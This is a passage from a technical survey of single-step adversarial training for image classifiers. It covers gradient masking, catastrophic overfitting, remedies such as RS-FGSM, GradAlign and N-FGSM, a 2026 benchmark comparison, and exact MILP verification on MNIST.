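Comparing a single-step attack with a multi-step one can reveal this kind of masking. On a robust network, the extra steps lower accuracy by a few points. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) proposes a large gap as a warning sign, because it means the gradient at the clean image points in a poor direction. The checklist from Athalye and colleagues includes the opposite symptom, a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, which suggests the longer attack is getting stuck. An FGSM-trained network typically shows the large gap, so an evaluator who checked only whether the single-step attack was stronger would miss the masking.

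Another test is to compute perturbations on a different network and transfer them to the target. Such an attack doesn't use the target's weights, so it should do worse than a direct attack. Tramèr and colleagues found this on an ordinary Inception v3, which had an error rate of 69.6% under a direct single-step attack and 43.8% under one transferred from Inception v4. On the adversarially trained version, the transferred attack did better, producing an error rate of 36.3% compared with 26.6% for the direct attack. This result undercut the 2016 paper's argument that, because multi-step examples rarely transfer, the trained network had some indirect protection against attackers who could not see its weights.

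Tramèr and colleagues also tried taking a random step before the gradient step, to escape the misleading region around the clean image:

x′ = x + a · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − a) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)), with a = ε/2.

This attack is called R+FGSM. Its least-likely-class version raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8% while computing only one gradient. An attack that took two gradient steps raised the error to only 58.3%, which means that, close to the image, a random first step worked better than a step along the gradient.

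Evaluators can also avoid gradients altogether by using SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's outputs, so masking can't block it in the same way. They can also plot the loss. Gomes plotted it along the gradient direction away from test images and found that it rises slowly on a robust network, while on a masked network it rises sharply next to the image and then drops, so a full-size step overshoots the peak. Tramèr and colleagues saw similar sharp curvature on ImageNet.

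Gomes applied several of these tests to CIFAR-10 networks, including one whose FGSM training had collapsed. All figures are accuracies in percent, and both training and attacks used ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| FGSM, no collapse | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
| FGSM, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

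Every accuracy is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test sample of about 200 images. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but the fall from 73% to zero is too large to be sampling error. SPSA is a weaker attack than FGSM on the two networks that did not collapse, yet it reduces the collapsed network's accuracy to almost zero.

Some tests miss the fault. An attacker who may change pixels without limit should reduce any network to 0% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues treat anything higher as a warning sign. The collapsed network fell to 0%, so it passed this test. The tent with v = 2 would pass the comparison of single-step and multi-step attacks, because both miss its failure when they start from the clean input. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list of warning signs may not cover every case.

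### Adding a random start

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in both attacks and training. An MNIST network they trained on R+FGSM examples classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack. Their preferred remedy was to add perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, which the network in training could not weaken. For Inception v3 this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%, but direct multi-step attacks still succeeded about as often as before.

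Wong and colleagues got the idea of a random start from "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019. This method trains on each batch of images several times in a row and uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Each perturbation update is a full-size FGSM step, yet the resulting networks withstood PGD. The method starts each new batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for a perturbation made for one set of images to suit another, and guessed that the benefit came from starting with a nonzero perturbation.

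Their own method, which later papers call RS-FGSM, processes each training image as follows:

1. Draw every coordinate of δ at random, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Clip every coordinate of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Update the weights using the loss at x + δ.

The step size matters because the perturbation is clipped. If ε = 8/255 and a coordinate's gradient entry is positive, a step of α = 8/255 leaves that coordinate's perturbation between 0 and 8/255, and it reaches the full 8/255 half the time. With α = 10/255, the perturbation ends between 2/255 and 8/255 and reaches the full value 62.5% of the time. With α = 16/255, it reaches 8/255 from any starting point, so the attacked image sits on a corner of the box, as in plain FGSM, and the random start affects only where the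 method measures the gradient.

The older R+FGSM starts each coordinate at plus or minus ε/2 and moves it by another ε/2, so it can end only at −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues compared the two recipes on MNIST at ε = 0.3 over ten runs each. R+FGSM training averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so some runs must have failed while others did fairly well. Replacing only the starting distribution raised the average to 72.9%. Changing only the step size, from ε/2 to ε, lowered it to 26.5%. Both changes together gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The failure in 2017 therefore seems to have come from details of the random start, and a single run would have been an unreliable test of the method.

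### The results at ε = 8/255

For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network using two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. They used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises steadily from zero and then falls back. FGSM training ran for 30 epochs and PGD training with seven steps (PGD-7) for 40. They evaluated the networks using PGD with 50 steps of 2/255, restarted from ten random points, and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly in all ten runs. The table shows averages over three training runs, all with the fast schedule.

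| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| RS-FGSM, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| RS-FGSM, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| RS-FGSM, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
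| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats per batch | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

Comparing a zero start with a random start supports the guess about "free" training. Clean accuracy hardly differs, but accuracy under PGD rises from 0% with a zero start to 44% with a random one. Even starting from a perturbation left over from unrelated images gives 42%.

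The paper's claim that RS-FGSM is as effective as PGD training is too strong. It holds against the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD-7 in 2017, with a different network and a weaker test attack. Under the same fast schedule, PGD-7 beat the best RS-FGSM result by 4.6 points, though it also had ten more epochs. The time saving is real, but only part of it comes from using one step instead of seven. Wong and colleagues measured almost 83 hours for the original PGD-7 code on their hardware. The new schedule and other changes to the set-up cut PGD-7 to 69 minutes, and replacing seven steps with one cut the time to 12. When they trained each method only until it reached 45% under PGD, RS-FGSM took 6.3 minutes and PGD-7 took 17.5, a factor of less than three.

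On ImageNet, RS-FGSM was about as robust as "free" training. At ε = 2/255, RS-FGSM reached 43.43% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training, and "free" training reached 43.28% after 52 hours. However, RS-FGSM had lower clean accuracy, 60.90% against 64.37%.

### How the collapse unfolds

Wong and colleagues called the failure in the 0.00% rows catastrophic overfitting. For a number of epochs, FGSM training from zero goes well, and the network becomes reasonably robust to both PGD and FGSM. Then, over about two epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to 0% while the network keeps improving against FGSM. The collapse doesn't show up in the training loss or in clean accuracy, which for the two collapsed networks is among the highest in the table.

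Accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to one way of perturbing them. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a network performs worse on new data than on its training data.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) reports much the same pattern on a larger CIFAR-10 network. FGSM and PGD examples at 8/255 produced similar losses after 4,000 weight updates, but after 60,000 the PGD loss was far higher and the loss surface had changed from smooth to sharply curved. The network's outputs on single-step and multi-step examples began to diverge after roughly 8,000 updates. In a network trained with PGD, the two losses stayed close throughout.

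Wong and colleagues report that a zero start, too large a step, and certain learning-rate schedules and training lengths can trigger the collapse. With a random start, robustness improved as the step size grew to 10/255, but fell to 0% with steps above 11/255. Because the best step size was so close to those that failed, someone who tuned it using FGSM accuracy could easily have chosen one that was too large.

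Wong and colleagues suspected that the collapse came from a lack of variety in the training examples. When FGSM starts from a zero perturbation, its examples lie on the corners of the allowed box, and the network may learn to be robust only there. They found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network lay more often in the interior, while those against a network that had not collapsed lay mostly near the edge of the box. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and later researchers studied the causes further, along with repairs that work at larger radii.

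Their own remedy was early stopping. At the end of each epoch they ran a five-step PGD attack, without restarts, on a single batch of 128 training images. If accuracy on the batch suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. The check takes very little computation, and the collapse is so abrupt that a small sample reveals it.

Early stopping raised PGD accuracy to 38.86% for the zero start and 40.38% for the step of 16/255, but clean accuracy was about 71% for both, about 13 points below RS-FGSM with a step of 10/255. Part of this loss probably comes from cutting the schedule short. The training times suggest that the runs ended about two-thirds of the way through, when the learning rate was still high and the network had not converged. Early stopping therefore improves a run that would otherwise collapse, but a run that never collapses reaches higher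 clean and PGD accuracy.

### Masked by nature, or robust until it fails?

Vivek and Babu argued that single-step training produces "pseudo robustness", in which the network masks its gradients and only looks robust. The case for this view is that a random start does not remove the degenerate minimum, one of two that Tramèr and colleagues described, because the network's weights still shape the attack it trains on. If training were always liable to end up there, one would expect the erratic R+FGSM runs and the collapse at larger steps. Vivek and Babu still used single-step training, but they thought it needed an explicit penalty on masking. One of their penalties keeps the network's outputs on FGSM examples close to those on multi-step examples, which brings back some of the computation that single-step training was meant to save. They reported results on par with multi-step training.

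Wong and colleagues held that the robustness is real until training collapses, and that anyone can detect the collapse. RS-FGSM networks kept 44 to 46% accuracy against an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. If masking explained their good results, the stronger attack should have destroyed them, as it did for the collapsed networks. Zero-start networks kept almost 39% when training stopped before the collapse. Vivek and Babu's own measurements also support this view, since FGSM and PGD losses were close together early in training. The uncollapsed FGSM network that Gomes tested supports it too, with accuracies within two points of the PGD-trained network's under every attack in the table above.

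Much of this disagreement goes away when the objective is separated from the training run. Tramèr and colleagues proved a result about the objective's minima, but gradient descent may not reach a bad minimum in 30 epochs. In the 2020 experiments, training produced networks that resist PGD, though in some runs further training destroyed that resistance. "By nature" is therefore too strong a description of RS-FGSM at ε = 8/255. But RS-FGSM isn't dependable either, since it works at a step size of 10/255 and fails completely just above 11/255, so anyone using it needed to run the PGD check.

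Neither side could say how robust the networks that avoided collapse were. The 0.00% results are conclusive because PGD found an adversarial example for practically every image, but the 46.06% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works. They also warn that researchers have tuned existing attacks against existing defences.

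Stronger attacks lowered that limit. Gomes tested a network that Wong and colleagues had released and measured 49.5% accuracy under 25-step PGD but 42.5% under AutoAttack. Eight other published defences in the same table showed no sign of masking, and their accuracies fell by between 1 and 8 points from PGD to AutoAttack, so a 7-point drop is near the top of the range but not unusual. SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD, leaving accuracy at 60.0%, as expected on a network with useful gradients. The accuracy of another defence, Adversarial Interpolation, fell from 73.5% under PGD to 39.0% under AutoAttack. Masking had made even a multi-step attack ineffective there, so high accuracy under PGD does not by itself rule out masking.

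To give sceptical readers more than attack results, Wong and colleagues ran an exact verifier on small MNIST networks trained with RS-FGSM. Verification would have taken too long for networks trained on larger datasets, including CIFAR-10, so they had to rely on attacks for those.

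## Single-step training at larger perturbations

RS-FGSM, which is FGSM training with a random start, withstood long PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but it fails at slightly larger radii. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained 18-layer networks at every radius from 1/255 to 16/255, with five runs each. They attacked each network at the radius used to train it, with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. RS-FGSM worked up to 9/255, but its accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. "Free" training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at somewhat larger radii.

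Early stopping recovers part of the robustness, but the gap to ten-step PGD training (PGD-10) grows with the radius. At 8/255, RS-FGSM with early stopping reached 45.60% accuracy under PGD attack, about 5 points below the 50.48% from PGD-10 training. At 16/255, it reached 22.24%, more than 8 points below PGD-10's 30.65%.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues guessed that a random start helps by adding variety, since plain FGSM trains only on the corners of the allowed box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 training but moving each finished perturbation to a corner before using it. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, as good as ordinary PGD-10 training, so training only on corners does no harm if the attack takes several steps to choose the corner.

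Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a step size of α, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the mean squared change to a coordinate in RS-FGSM is

−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3.

With the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the mean squared perturbation per coordinate is 0.79ε², so a typical coordinate moves by about 0.89ε. At ε = 8/255 that is roughly 7/255, while plain FGSM always moves the full 8/255. The error of FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so FGSM is more reliable when the perturbation is shorter.

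If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do as well as RS-FGSM. With early stopping it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for RS-FGSM and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. This is good evidence that length matters at 8/255, but a shorter step can't fully solve the problem at larger radii, because training then doesn't cover the outer part of the box.

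### Local linearity and the GradAlign penalty

FGSM finds the worst case whenever the loss gradient is the same everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way.

A plain FGSM run at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until the loss surface became less linear, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so a single step was nearly as effective an attack as PGD.

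Low alignment means that the attack may be unreliable, but it doesn't by itself show that the network is vulnerable. In the two-neuron tent network, the slope at x = 0.1 has the same sign as the slope at 57% of the points in the range and the opposite sign at the other 43%, so the alignment is 0.14. The alignment is the same for every positive v, including v = 1, where the network is robust.

To find out which weights cause the bend, they trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters at ε = 10/255, and it collapsed too. One filter had turned into an edge detector of a kind known to amplify pixel noise. On a clean image, the ReLUs behind this filter were mostly off, but slight random noise switched nearly half on, which changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify individual filters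 that were responsible.

These are unstable ReLUs, which cause problems for FGSM and also make verification slow, though for different reasons.

GradAlign, their remedy, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the FGSM loss:

Ω = average of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ],

where each coordinate of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so a network can't lower it by making its gradients small. To reduce Ω, training has to differentiate a gradient with respect to the weights, which means backpropagating twice. This makes GradAlign about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

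With the penalty, FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any tested radius, including 24/255 and 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. It also kept the clean accuracy of PGD-10 training, which early stopping usually reduces. Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed the linearity directly and the collapse went away, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. Their ImageNet results support that link less clearly. Plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so the penalty was not needed there. At 6/255, RS-FGSM lost its robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with several random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

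In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed ELLE, a linearity penalty that takes less compute. It picks two random points in the box and a third on the line between them, and penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value obtained by interpolating linearly between the losses at the first two. This requires only extra loss evaluations, not double backpropagation.

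### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a remedy that needs no penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, treats noise as a change to the training image and attacks the noisy image instead of the clean one:

1. Draw every coordinate of η uniformly between −2ε and 2ε, and add η to the image.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
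4. Update the weights on the result, without clipping it back to the box around the clean image.

N-FGSM can move a pixel up to 3ε from its original value, so it trains on points outside the region where the network has to be robust. In RS-FGSM, the noise and the attack together must stay within ε. If the noise is large, clipping removes much of the gradient step, and the perturbation becomes more like pure noise. In the N-FGSM paper's tests at 8/255, adding the clipping back lowered robustness, and more so with stronger noise. Without clipping, weak noise did not prevent the collapse at large radii.

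N-FGSM contradicts the explanation based on length. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, a typical coordinate moves by about 1.5ε, compared with 0.89ε for RS-FGSM, yet N-FGSM avoids the collapse and RS-FGSM doesn't. The experiment with the 7/255 step showed that a shorter perturbation can prevent the collapse at 8/255, but it isn't necessary. N-FGSM's results fit the explanation based on linearity better. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces and found that N-FGSM left them as undistorted as GradAlign did, so strong noise seems to smooth the loss without an explicit penalty.

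Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise on the image.

De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with a third of the computation. In their runs, RS-FGSM failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked at that radius. Both groups used much the same set-up, so 8/255 is evidently close to the radius at which RS-FGSM starts to fail.

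### Causing the collapse by changing the data

None of this explains why a network bends its loss surface in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the training data. They gave each class its own coarse pattern v(y), with every entry equal to 1 or −1, and added it faintly to every image of that class:

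x̃ = x + β·v(y).

The pattern reveals the label, and β sets the pattern's strength. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can erase the pattern completely if ε is at least β.

They then ran FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255, radii at which training on the original CIFAR-10 images does not collapse. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and ended up about as robust as on the original images. When β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification, and robust accuracy was high. When β was close to ε, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD fell to zero. They found the same effect on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two sets of larger images, and with a wider network.

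To see what the networks had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images without patterns and on images carrying another class's pattern. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, a PGD-trained network used both the picture and the pattern, while a network trained without any attack used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed around epoch 8, and afterwards like the one trained without attacks. The researchers conclude that the collapse is a shortcut, because robust classification requires complicated features of the picture and a network that disables the single-step attack can go back to using easy ones.

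The experiment changed the data and held the training method fixed, so it shows that easy but fragile features can cause a collapse. It is harder to tell whether such features cause it on ordinary photographs, because nobody can list the easy features of a natural image and remove them. That explanation does fit the rise in clean accuracy that often accompanies the collapse.

### One protocol for twenty-one methods

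By 2026 there were many more remedies, but most had been tested on different networks with different schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented 21 training methods and ran each three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. All runs used an 18-layer network, 100 epochs and no extra data, at a radius of 8/255. All methods except one PGD baseline also used weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of its weights during training. For each run, they kept the network from the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

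The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for ten of the methods. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images across a batch, FGSM-PGI starts its attack from perturbations computed earlier in training, and LIET removes label information during training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
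| PGD, weights averaged | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 | 44 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 21.21 | 18.81 | 49 |

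Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods easily surpass PGD without weight averaging, but that comparison is uneven because the single-step methods used averaging. When PGD also uses averaging, the best single-step methods come within half a point of it on the two CIFAR datasets and match it on Tiny-ImageNet, in less than half the time. The gap is still much smaller than the 4.6 points that separated RS-FGSM from PGD-7 in 2020. The results also confirm N-FGSM's threefold saving over GradAlign at about the same robustness. Pan is also an author of LIET, which ranks near the top, but the code and configurations are public, so others can check the ranking.

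Selecting the best epoch hides most collapses. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 because the selected network was saved before the collapse, as with early stopping. The spread between runs is a better measure of reliability. RS-FGSM has a standard deviation of 5.33 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM.

ELLE's standard deviation there is 25.27 points, so its average is a poor summary of its runs. If two of the three runs did equally well, the published averages and deviations imply that those two reached about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack and the third about 3%. The same calculation gives the third run about 37% under PGD with 50 steps. A network like that would have passed the five-step PGD check that Wong and colleagues recommended, as well as most published evaluations of the time.

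Smaller discrepancies of the same kind appear elsewhere in the benchmark. LIET is 1.8 points more accurate than PGD training with averaging under 50-step PGD (55.97% to 54.17%), but half a point less accurate under AutoAttack. SSAT, which is based on an earlier analysis of the collapse, drops from 51.46% under 50-step PGD to 38.33% under AutoAttack. PGD accuracy overstates the robustness of some single-step methods more than that of PGD training, so only the AutoAttack column gives a fair ranking.

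### Drift that the training loss barely registers

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by retraining plain FGSM under the benchmark's protocol and saving two networks every 100 batches, one with the current weights and one with their running average. Between two consecutive saves, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

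He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the whole path. On the paths that ended in a collapsed network, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its robustness. Pan infers that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't move them back.

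This agrees with the theorem of Tramèr and colleagues that the FGSM objective has a degenerate minimum alongside the robust one. It also shows that no barrier of high loss separated the two kinds of network in these runs. But the flatness may be partly due to the benchmark's label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target that leaves some probability on the wrong classes. With ten classes and the smoothing strength used here, the loss is about 1.4 even for perfect predictions, and 2.3 for guessing. If Pan's loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is a sizeable part of that range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also recorded a doubling of FGSM accuracy during a collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a training loss that hardly changes.

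Pan tested the idea by changing the weights during training. His base method combines FGSM with two penalties on differences between clean and attacked outputs, and on CIFAR-10 it collapsed in two of four runs. He added a rule that resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best. With the rule, none of four runs collapsed, and average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%, practically the same as PGD training with averaging. Resetting one run at a fixed epoch, regardless of its accuracy, rescued it almost as well, so the recovery comes from the reset itself.

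The result depends heavily on when the reset happens, though. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.94%. Resetting also fails for plain FGSM, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another of his runs, the model lost its robustness on test images while validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high, so the rule did not trigger.

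### A trigger in the perturbation

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, and the trained network assigns any image with that pattern to a chosen class. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsing network produces its own triggers, because the FGSM perturbations for each class come to share a pattern and the network learns to recognise the class from it. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016, and the patterns that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added by hand.

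The main test discourages the shared pattern by keeping a running average of the perturbation for each class and adding a term that rewards individual perturbations for differing from it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, RS-FGSM alone ended at 0.00% accuracy under both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. With the extra term, it didn't collapse and ended at 21.00% and 14.76%, respectively. But the term also makes the perturbations more varied in general, so the test can't establish that removing a trigger caused the improvement.

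One of their measurements is hard to reconcile with the theory. The perturbations of different classes were clearly distinguishable before a collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. If perturbations carry a strong trigger for each class, the opposite should happen. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is weak and makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

They also borrowed remedies from work on backdoors. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images could return a collapsed network to stable training, though they warn that the collapse tends to recur. Collapsed networks also had a few weights far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers was a more lasting remedy and kept all three RS-FGSM runs stable at 16/255, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.70%. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse.

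In the same comparison, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs, at half the radius where Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported it stable. The two groups used different training settings, and the penalty strength has to suit the setting. A remedy that works reliably in its original setting may need retuning in others, which uses some of the computation that single-step training saves.

These explanations are more compatible than their titles make them sound. FGSM fails when the loss surface is curved. Easy features push the network toward that state, and a training loss that barely changes would explain why the network can reach it and stay there. The trigger theory, which has the weakest support, adds a claim about what the network learns from the perturbation. No experiment has yet tested all of these explanations on the same training runs.

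### Medical images, where the usual fixes fail

Most of this evidence comes from a few datasets of small everyday images. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) also tested medical images. On PathMNIST at 8/255, N-FGSM reached 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. AAER, which penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than that of the clean image, reached 1.89%, although both methods do well on CIFAR-10. *SORA* used one configuration per method for all datasets, which disadvantages methods that need tuning, but a search for better settings found none that worked on PathMNIST without reducing accuracy elsewhere.

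Their own method, SORA, reached 35.54%, with a clean accuracy of 84.88%. It adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. Training computes one gradient g at the starting point for the attack and, while updating the weights, can obtain a second gradient g′ at the attacked point almost for free. SORA computes

r = sign(g)·g′ / (|g₁| + … + |g_d|),

which is 1 when the loss is linear and falls when the slope flattens out along the step. A running average v of this ratio sets the largest step for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − v), with an upper limit of 2ε. At ε = 8/255 the limit applies as long as v is above about 0.68. If v drops to zero, the largest step shrinks to about 5/255. SORA then draws a separate step for every coordinate, uniformly between zero and the largest step.

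On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its upper limit for nearly all of training, so the adjustment made little difference. On PathMNIST the step kept changing, and removing the adjustment cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. This supports the view that curvature causes the failure, on data very different from the images where researchers first saw it. It also means that success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that a single-step method is safe to use on a new kind of image.

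Teymourian and colleagues also found a symptom of a collapsed network. A network trained with FGSM at 8/255 did well against FGSM at 6/255 but poorly at 2/255. A smaller perturbation should be easier to resist, so the network had learned to handle particular distances along the gradient but not those in between. An evaluator can check for this using only single-step attacks.

### Robust to attacks, still unverified

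These experiments largely settle the dispute between Vivek and Babu, who saw masking in single-step training, and Wong and colleagues, who saw real robustness followed by a collapse. Before a collapse, FGSM and PGD find nearly the same loss, and the gradients agree across the box. The best single-step networks also keep about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which masking can't easily explain because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Masking does occur after a collapse. Pan found that accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the network. The ELLE and SSAT results show a less dramatic failure, in which a network looks robust to long PGD attacks but loses much or nearly all of its accuracy under AutoAttack.

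Researchers measured all of these robust accuracies by attacking the networks, so the figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion only attacked their own networks, though they mention that others have formally verified small adversarially trained ones. The later papers also compare methods by their accuracy under attack.

Keeping the loss locally linear would not make these networks easy to verify with interval bounds. Gradient alignment is an average over random points, while a proof has to cover every point in the box. Even a network that is perfectly linear over the box can have very loose IBP bounds, because IBP ignores cancellation between positive and negative paths. Neither GradAlign nor N-FGSM explicitly discourages such paths. They might reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, though, which would help an exact verifier.

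## Exact verification of FGSM-trained networks on MNIST

The most direct evidence that FGSM training can give provable robustness comes from MNIST. Wong and colleagues trained two small networks at ε = 0.3, one with RS-FGSM and one with PGD, and ran an exact verifier on both. The verifier proved about 97% of test images robust for each network, but only at ε = 0.1, a third of the training radius.

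Both networks have two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. They have 4,804 ReLUs each, which is very few for an image classifier. The FGSM attack used a step of 1.25ε, and the PGD attack used 40 steps of 0.01. The PGD accuracies in the table come from a stronger attack, with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training at ε = 0.3 | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
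|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |

Wong and colleagues call the two methods "nearly indistinguishable" here, which is fair at ε = 0.1. The difference of 0.1 points is ten images if the verifier ran on the whole test set, too few to favour FGSM. They report no verified accuracy at ε = 0.3 because, according to a footnote, the verification problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time. They don't name a solver or a time limit, so it is unclear how much computation the proofs at 0.1 took or how much more those at 0.3 would have needed.

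In *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2020) repeated the MNIST experiment while testing a more varied way to choose FGSM's starting point. Their RS-FGSM network reached 88.34% accuracy under PGD attack at ε = 0.3 and their PGD-trained network reached 89.04%, close to the earlier figures. They describe these as exact verification results, but the table contains only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so it supports the earlier attack results but not the verification results.

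### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

For the proofs, Wong and colleagues used a method from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). A linear program minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. A network's affine layers are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment.

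Take an unstable ReLU with input z and output a, where z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The encoding adds one binary variable s, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and four constraints:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·s

a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

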